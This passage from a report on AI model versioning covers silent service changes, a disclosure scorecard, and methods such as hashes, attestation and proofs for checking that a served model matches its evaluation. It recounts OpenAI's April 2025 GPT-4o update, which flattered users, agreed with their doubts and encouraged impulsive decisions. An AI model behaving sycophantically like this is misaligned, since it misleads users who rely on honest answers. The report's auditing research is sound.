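The coding test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version had added text around its code, and that the researchers had counted this as a failure without checking whether the code itself was correct. They acknowledge that the change still broke products that ran the output directly.

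On other tests, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% for questions that require combining several facts and fell from 86.6% to 82.1% for a medical exam. The study compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered openly, so it is evidence of how much scores can change when an alias moves from one snapshot to the next. It is not evidence of hidden changes within a snapshot.

### What the Silent Updates Scorecard measures

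In 2026, Abraham and Bucknall examined how well companies disclose changes like these. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services, which run models for other companies' customers. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety reports, plus four that apply only to hosts.

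One person scored all the companies using public documents and ordinary customer access. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 evidence entries supported the scores, without scoring the companies independently. This audit should have caught factual errors, but it can't show how often a second rater would have given a different score, which matters for questions that require judgement.

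| Finding | Developers |
|---|---|
| Expose versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Maintain a changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publish quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Document a name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Document behaviour changes in existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| List the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in their notes | 2 of 9 |
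| Name the evaluated snapshot in a safety report | 1 of 9, partly |
| Let an outsider match the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The number for behaviour changes is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall give it as both "four of nine" and 3/9 in the same sentence. Either way, developers announce new models and prices much more reliably than changes to existing models. Chatbots are even harder to track, because none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and a service for programmers discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is using.

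OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta scored lowest, with 8. The average was 16.4. Cohere got 22 points, but two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it, so its percentage is slightly higher than OpenAI's. Meta's service was in preview or had a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the rater could check.

Anthropic is the developer that partly names the snapshot it evaluated. It writes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot, and the model's name refers to one fixed snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall count this as partial because some dangerous-capability results are again the highest among those from several snapshots.

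The zero in the last row depends on a strict reading of the question. In their scoring guide, Abraham and Bucknall ask whether an outsider can use public information to map a served model to a published evaluation. A customer who requests claude-opus-4-7 can do that fairly well by opening the Opus 4.7 card. In the main text, they also require that the outsider be able to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones the company tested. No developer offers that, and it would take more than better documents. It would need a technical check, such as the content hashes that the host Replicate uses to identify versions.

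The strict reading is reasonable for catching a company that misstates what it serves. For the more common problem of working out which model a score refers to, the row of zeros understates the differences among the nine developers.

### Where the link breaks for GPT-5

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as their main example because OpenAI documented it unusually well, with a system card of about forty pages and safety scores for several variants. OpenAI calls the two main variants gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking in the *GPT-5 system card*, but programmers request a dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.

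OpenAI explains in the card that programmers get direct access to the thinking model, so they can work out which variant's scores to read, but not which dated snapshot produced those scores. The obvious guess is the one dated 7 August 2025, the launch date, but OpenAI could have tested a slightly earlier version.

In ChatGPT, it is harder to tell even which variant answered. A router sends each message to the fast model or the thinking model, depending on how difficult the message seems and what the user asks for. After a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of both models answer instead. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as how often people switch models by hand, so the share of answers from each model can change from week to week without a new snapshot. A safety score for gpt-5-thinking describes only some of the answers people get when they choose GPT-5.

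### One model on several services

Customers can often get a model from its developer or from a host such as Amazon or Microsoft, and the two services may differ even if the model's name is the same. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own service for programmers doesn't have. The extra filters could make a model look safer on a test of harmful requests, but they could also lower its score on a biology test by blocking legitimate questions.

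Precision can differ too. Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a format with about four bits per weight. Groq offers the same weights but doesn't disclose the precision, and the other five hosts don't disclose it for the models they run. If a model scores lower on one of these six services, an outsider can't rule out rounding as the cause. Six of the seven hosts nevertheless got three of the four points for hosting, and Fireworks AI got two. Together AI was one of the six, so it must have missed a different point that the other five earned.

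A model's retirement date can also differ between its developer's service and Amazon's. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Amazon kept serving it until August 2026. A later retirement can confuse customers who read on the developer's site that the model no longer exists, but it gives testers more time to re-run an old model on a revised benchmark. METR could no longer do this for some of the models it had tested earlier.

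Anthropic stated in 2025 that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform. The weights may well have been identical, but events in August and September of that year showed that the answers could still differ.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

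OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT was released and then withdrawn. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Someone who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT every day that week could have measured, under the same name, the old model, the new one, the new one with a different prompt, and the old one again.

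OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little detail. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April. The detailed one followed on 2 May. By then, many users had complained.

OpenAI's evaluations before the release did not reveal the model's flattery. Its standard tests "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried the new version in a trial liked it. The flattery may even have improved the trial results, since people tend to enjoy it. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, contributed to the problem for the same reason. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight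 to the trial.

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no test for sycophancy in its release process. An outsider comparing the usual published benchmarks before and after the update would probably have found little sign of the problem, because mathematics and coding scores can stay the same while a model becomes much worse at telling people they are wrong. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and promised to announce even subtle updates.

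### Three faults behind Claude's worse answers

In August 2025, many users noticed worse answers from Anthropic's models, even though the weights did not change. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three faults in how it ran the models, and *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains these faults.

From 5 August, Anthropic's router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take longer inputs. The misrouting affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also gives this figure.

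From 25 August, a faulty setting on servers with Google's chips caused a different problem. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The problem affected Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

The remaining fault was in sampling. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable next pieces of text, and this method sometimes dropped the most probable one. An earlier workaround had hidden the problem until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

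Anthropic disclosed all this in stages. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened an investigation in early September and described two of the faults on 9 September, five weeks after the earliest one began. It said then that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that it was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Anthropic published the full account on 17 September, including the 16% peak and the fact that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

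In the 9 September notice, Anthropic also said the routing fault was resolved. It had fixed the routing on 4 September, but later said the fix didn't reach every platform until 18 September. Someone who relied on the notice and re-ran a test on 10 September could still have encountered the fault on some platforms.

The effect of the faults varied widely by platform. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The other two faults affected neither service. Two testers using the same dated snapshot on the same day could have got answers of different quality on different platforms.

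Existing evaluations missed the problem here too. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. By a rough calculation, the average score would also have moved very little. If going to the wrong server cuts a request's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and 0.8% of requests are affected, the average falls by 0.16 points. Even in the worst hour, it falls by 3.2 points, about one standard error on a 200-question test.

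Individual users could see many more failures than average, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. Anthropic has since started continuously running quality evaluations on the systems customers use, which should detect routing errors better than tests run elsewhere.

As part of the repair, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and told customers they might need to readjust a sampling setting. Scores from before the faults may therefore differ slightly from scores after the repair, even though the model's name and weights are the same and the system was working both times.

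### Why companies change a service without notice

Some changes are urgent. If OpenAI had waited for a new version name and new evaluations before rewriting GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night, millions of people would have had the harmful behaviour for longer. A company may also have good reason not to describe a new safety filter in detail if the description would help people get around it. In both cases, the company can still publish a dated note afterwards.

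Efficiency is a more routine motive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to its programming tool, all meant to save time or text. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short.

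Anthropic reversed or repaired all three by 20 April. A message in the program had explained the lower effort setting to users. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal tests before a broader set of evaluations found a 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Programmers who used the models directly were unaffected, so benchmark results obtained that way remained correct, but they were a poor guide to what Claude Code users were getting.

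Users complained that Anthropic had not been open about the problems. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full, which it did on 23 April. By then, users had been seeing the forgetfulness caused by one bug for four weeks without an explanation. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because Anthropic's engineers took over a week to find the bug, and complaints about it were mixed up with complaints about the other changes.

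Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist stricter disclosure because it would add costs, expose them to more audits and leave them less freedom to adjust their services. They also caution that a low score on their Scorecard is "not evidence of misconduct or deceptive intent". A developer could record every prompt, filter and snapshot internally and still get no points for it, because the Scorecard only counts what outsiders can see.

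## Checking that a served model is the one that was evaluated

A customer who suspects that a service no longer runs the model in the published evaluation can test the service without access to its internals, usually for less than a dollar. The customer compares the service's answers with those of a known copy of the model, or with the service's own earlier answers. This can show that something has changed but not what, and getting stronger evidence requires the provider's help.

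### Comparing two sets of answers

Asking a model to identify itself works badly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers usually included their family name and developer, but details such as size or precision were right less than 5% of the time. Adding a one-line system prompt often made a model answer that it was a different one.

Comparing single answers doesn't work either, because a model's output is partly random. Even with that randomness switched off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from local copies of the same two models in 100 attempts. Differences in hardware and software can change one word, which can then change every word after it.

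Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers statistically instead. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, for example 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a reference, such as the published weights running on the auditor's own computer, and ten from the service, with the same settings.
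3. Calculate a distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets, and calculate the distance again. Do this about 1,000 times. If hardly any of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(p,p')]+\mathbb{E}[k(q,q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

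Here p and p′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two answers from the service, k measures how similar two answers are, and 𝔼 is the average over random pairs. Gao and colleagues use a k that counts the positions at which both answers have the same token or character. If the service and the reference behave identically, the three terms cancel. If answers resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source, the result is above zero.

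Suppose a prompt has one-word answers, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference model returns "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the service returns "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5, two service answers with probability 0.82, and one answer from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

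Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had quantized or watermarked. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as coming from a particular service.) With ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

### Eleven of 31 Llama services

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues used the test on nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. They checked 31 endpoints, each one model on one company's service, and 11 failed. These were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks AI's four and one of Replicate's two. The endpoints of Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale all passed.

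False alarms can't explain this result. The researchers used a 1% significance level, at which chance would flag about 0.3 of 31 endpoints, and they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Harmless software differences are harder to rule out. Cai and colleagues warn that these can produce large distances even when a reputable host runs the right model.

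Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies that passed every part of the audit. The paper discloses this and says that no audited company saw the results before publication. Anyone can repeat the audit with the published code for less than $1 per endpoint for each set of prompts.

A failed test does not mean that a benchmark score has fallen. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which is a large difference in behaviour. But on a coding benchmark, the distance between two services explained only 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were. Cai and colleagues compared original models directly with 8-bit versions:

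| Model and benchmark | Original | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, GPQA Diamond | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 20.4% | 15.2% |

Quantization barely affected one of these scores, raised another and cut the third by a quarter. After a service fails the test, rerunning the benchmark is the only way to find out whether a score still holds.

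An outsider can't use the weights of a closed model such as Claude as a reference, but can use earlier answers from the same service. A tester could save 250 answers on the day of an evaluation and later check whether the service's new answers still match them. This would cost little and link the check to the published score. The tester would have to keep the prompts private, because a provider that knew them could give them special treatment.

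### Watching a service for cents a year

Model Equality Testing is cheap to run once but expensive to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost by requesting a single token. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which contain far more information than the chosen token does.

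The researchers send the prompt "x" repeatedly and record the log probabilities of the first token. The values wobble between identical requests, partly because the server processes other customers' requests in the same batch. The researchers therefore average the values for each token over an earlier and a later period, and calculate

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\,\text{earlier}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{later}}\right|$$

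where n is the number of different tokens seen and ā the average log probability of each. Random reshuffling then shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

The comparison of methods used 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, many of them barely different from the original. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test result than an unaltered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

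| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and one answer to each prompt per hour. The comparison used ten answers per prompt, so at one answer per hour a change would take several hours to show up clearly. The log-probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which here means further training on one conversation. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the weights much less.

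Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. At the usual 5% level, an hourly test of a model that never changed would give about 440 a year. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only if S was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of which were among OpenAI's own 19. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable.

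Nobody has confirmed these changes, so the real false-alarm rate is unknown. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to the tokens changed.

The method's main weakness is that most services don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of working endpoints returned them. Anthropic's service did not when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

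*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by looking for the few prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest. With randomness switched off, a model should always pick the likeliest token, but on these prompts tiny rounding differences decide between the two, so the answer varies. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives one answer consistently.

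To find such prompts, the researchers send many very short ones three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five prompts as a reference, and later collect three more answers to each. One prompt would not be enough, because if a tie is perfectly even, three answers from an unchanged model will all agree a quarter of the time, which looks just like a broken tie. With five such prompts, an unchanged model gives three matching answers to every prompt in about one check in 1,000.

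Hourly checks with this method would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, with an AUC of 0.9. The closest method that also uses only the text of the answers, a version of Model Equality Testing with randomness switched off, reached an AUC of 0.88 for $67.

A 23-day trial on 53 real endpoints found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One matches Together AI's public changelog, which records that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion parameters. This is better evidence than the log-probability study has, though it is only one confirmed case. The method also can't cover every service, because a search for near-ties found them on only about three quarters of the endpoints checked.

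### Substitutions that escape the tests

Cai and colleagues studied which model substitutions a provider could make without being detected. They trained software to tell whether a text came from a full-precision model or an 8-bit version, but its accuracy stayed close to 50%, the same as guessing. Model Equality Testing did better on large models, but it failed when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version. On smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the quantized version. This is far below the median of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported, though their median also covers watermarks and coarser 4-bit versions, which may explain part of the gap.

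Rare faults are hard to catch for the same reason. Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. A tester who sent ten requests would have had an 8% chance of getting at least one affected answer, and would have needed to send about 370 for a 95% chance. The tester would also have had to recognise that the answer was unusual.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. A prompt that is just "x" is easy to recognise, though Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one caught making an unannounced change. Providers can also make the tests more expensive unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ended one-token requests there.

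Contracts are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms, or forbid competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it. Cohere, which came second on their disclosure scorecard, explicitly bans benchmarking.

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can make a much tighter comparison. In *DiFR* (2025), both sides use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, so the auditor can check an answer token by token instead of comparing two distributions. But the auditor also needs the weights and the model's full input, including any hidden prompt. The developer of a closed model might allow this for a government body or a contracted tester, but not for the public.

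### Hashes and signed logs

A provider can identify a model exactly, without releasing it, by publishing its cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. It works the same way on a file of several hundred gigabytes, so changing one weight out of billions gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

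For a model that anyone can download, a published hash is enough to link a score to a file. If Arena had required Meta to publish the hash of the Llama 4 Maverick version on its leaderboard, anyone could have found on release day that the downloadable file was different.

Customers of a hosted model never see the file, so they depend on the host to report the hash. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies they examined. An evaluator who records the hash still has to trust that Replicate runs the files it refers to, so Abraham and Bucknall slightly overstate the case when they write that the evaluator can later verify that the service is running an identical copy. The system is good protection against routine upgrades and mistakes, but not against a host that deliberately misreports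 what it runs.

A matching hash of the weights also doesn't verify the rest of the service. The weights didn't change when OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. Microsoft's extra content filters don't alter the weights of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's three faults in 2025 would all have left the hashes unchanged. A provider could also hash its system prompt, filters and sampling settings, so that a change to any of them would be visible even if the contents stayed secret.

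Hashes can also differ when nothing important has changed. Saving the same weights in another file format gives a new hash, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model is different.

A tester can protect an evaluation log by signing it digitally with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has edited a score since the log was signed. Signing costs almost nothing. A signed log of OpenAI's runs of GPT-6 Astra could have shown whether the hallucination rates of 4.2% and 2% came from two runs or from one run graded in two ways.

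A signed log can still be false. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts from providers as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". That is a good objection if the worry is fraud, but it matters less for most of the changes OpenAI, Anthropic and METR made to their figures, where the usual problem was missing information. A signature from an independent tester is also stronger evidence than one from the developer.

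A developer could still sign accurate logs of ten runs and publish only the best one. To prevent this, it could register each run in a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but no deletions, before anyone knows the score.

### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a shielded area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. A customer can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key. This process, called attestation, provides evidence that the hashed file is the one actually running, which a hash alone doesn't.

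*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to evaluations. The developer sends encrypted weights into the shielded area, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and grading software. Neither side sees the other's material, so the questions can't leak into training data. The program runs the test, and the chip signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the grading software. The statement goes into a transparency log.

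The model that customers later use runs in another shielded area, which won't start unless the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and that model's score. This would be a complete chain of custody, which Abraham and Bucknall did not find at any developer.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's servers using a 4-bit version of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model ran on ordinary processors because Amazon's shielded areas had no access to graphics chips (GPUs).

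| | Shielded processor | Same number of cores, unshielded | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by these figures that is the ratio for the unshielded processor. The shielded one costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, and newer GPUs have their own shielding. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a shielded Nvidia H100 and measured 3% less throughput with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% less with a single request. Larger models are harder to shield. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues could not spread a shielded model over several GPUs.

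To get around this limit, a developer can have a smaller, quantized version of a model audited and offer customers the full model. The chip attests that the quantized version was made from the full model, but not that the two would get the same score. In the prototype, the 4-bit version scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, although a shorter context may have contributed.

Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack shielded hardware. Song points out that the approach depends on particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic serves some Claude requests on Google's chips, so this kind of attestation would cover only part of its service. Attestation also doesn't cover a filter or router running outside the shielded area.

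### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced a given answer, without revealing the model or needing special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights but hides them. For each answer, it then computes a proof that the committed weights give that answer when applied to the question. Anyone can check the proof, and it is practically impossible to forge.

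*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes collecting such proofs for a whole test. (A zkSNARK is a compact type of zero-knowledge proof.) Together, the proofs certify that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score on public questions.

The obstacle has been the amount of computation these proofs require. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured it for GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured it for an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) generates proofs for answers from models with about 30 billion parameters. FlashProve, which Anthropic announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*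 (2026), works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters.

| System | Model | Length | Time to compute the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 16 tokens | 104 seconds on 32 processor threads |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | One inference | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
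| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds on one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | Batches of 1,024-token windows | About 9 seconds per window on one GPU |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things on different hardware, but progress has clearly been fast. Proving still takes longer than running the model. Solberg puts the factor at 41 to 50 for Sable, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts it at 70 to 95 for FlashProve.

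An overhead of that size is hard to justify for every customer's request but may be acceptable for an evaluation, which is run once. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If each question and answer on GPQA Diamond fit into that length, proofs for all 198 questions would cost about $13 and take one GPU five hours. At 16,384 tokens per question, they would take 22 hours. These estimates don't carry over to long agent tests. On BrowseComp, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 use up to 10 million tokens, about 600 times the longest sequence in Sable's measurements.

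Both new systems have limitations. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg its default proof covers only one token of output. An optional check covers the whole answer but is less strict. Neither option verifies the random choice of tokens or detects whether the provider has cut the answer short.

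The proofs apply to a slightly altered version of the model. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the results vary a little between machines, so both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted Qwen2.5 model in Sable has the same top-ranked next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For two newer Qwen models, the conversion changed scores on MMLU and the GSM8K mathematics problems by less than two points. For a proof to support a published score, the developer would have to run the test on the converted model and also serve that version to customers.

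Spot checks take much less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation and then reveals a randomly chosen path through them. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. However, each check reveals some weights and can miss a small deviation.

Song's FlashProve-Next combines spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs and does not require changes to the ordinary model. The provider commits to its weights, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens, so a secretly rewritten system prompt would no longer match the commitment. But by default, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time,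 so the method is not yet practical for large closed models.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the model gave certain answers and that the stated grading rule produces a certain score for them. A proof would have been equally valid for GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the faulty first version of FrontierMath and its 82% on the second.

### How the methods compare

A statistical test of a model's answers can detect the effects of a new system prompt, a filter or a server fault, but it can't identify the cause and misses small or rare changes. A hash detects even the smallest change to the weights, but it can't detect changes to anything else. A tester who saved both the answers and the hash on the day of an evaluation could later use them to narrow down the cause of a change. If the hash still matches but the answers differ, the cause is probably outside the weights, such as in the system prompt,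 a filter or the server.

| Method | What it establishes | Whom one must trust | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | The answers differ from a reference | Whoever supplied the reference | Under $1 per set of prompts | Substitution on a fifth of requests or fewer |
| Log-probability tracking | The service has changed since an earlier date | The provider, not to treat test prompts specially | $0.14 a year | Services that hide log probabilities |
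| Near-tie prompts | The service has changed since an earlier date | The provider, not to treat test prompts specially | About $2 a year | Services without near-ties |
| Hash of the weights | Two files are identical | The host, to run the file it names | Almost nothing | System prompt, filters, routing, server faults |
| Signed log | Nobody has edited the record since the signing | The signer | Almost nothing | False entries and unpublished runs |
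| Hardware attestation | Which weights and software ran | The chip's manufacturer | 3–15% of throughput on one GPU, 48 times the GPU cost in the processor prototype | Anything outside the shielded area |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model gave the answers | The cryptography and the checking software | 70 to 95 times ordinary computation for FlashProve | Faulty questions, and prompts or filters outside the commitment |

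## Copied scores and records that keep their source attached

Hashes and signed logs help only if a reader who sees a score can find them. Most people see a score after it has been copied into a rival's comparison table, a website that collects results, a research paper or a briefing for officials. The copy usually includes the model's name, the benchmark's name and the percentage, but omits the test version, settings and date.

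### How the details get lost

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) includes a results table that lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 38.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The model had solved 18 of 48 problems, or 37.5%, which Epoch AI had rounded to 38%. OpenAI presumably copied the rounded figure and added a decimal to match the rest of the column. The half-point difference is harmless, but the added decimal makes the figure look more exact than its source.

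OpenAI correctly listed the ordinary GPT-5.4 at 27.1%, its score for a single run. In the same article, Epoch AI also gave the model a score of 38%, counting a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Someone in a hurry could easily have copied that score instead, which would have been a worse mistake.

The next copy is often on an aggregator, a site that gathers scores from many sources. In mid-June 2026, LLM Stats gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.476 on "FrontierMath". That is 138 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of version 1, but LLM Stats did not list the tiers or the version beside the score.

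Researchers then draw on aggregators. Reuel and colleagues include LLM Stats among the sources for Evaluation Cards, their system for collecting and annotating published results. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they give 84.7% from LLM Stats and 98.9% from Artificial Analysis, while their introduction gives 99.4%, also via Artificial Analysis. All three scores could be right if they came from different effort settings, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

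Officials tend to be the last to receive copied scores. The policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. If one of them had written in April that the best models solve about half of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, that would have matched the published scores. By mid-June the best score was 87%, mostly because of repairs to the test, and a reader could not have told from the sentence that it was out of date.

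### A version 1 score still on display in October

OpenAI's table also lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 39.6% on Tier 4. OpenAI published that score on 23 April, seven weeks before version 2 of the test replaced the faulty first version. The accompanying table shows how the score appears in three places.

| Place | Figure | Test version given | Tester given | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement | 39.6% | None in the table | None in the table | Unchanged on 23 July |
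| Tech Jack Solutions | 40% | None | Unconfirmed | Article dates from before the repair |
| LLM Reference | 39.6% | None | "Not recorded" | Unchanged on 30 October |

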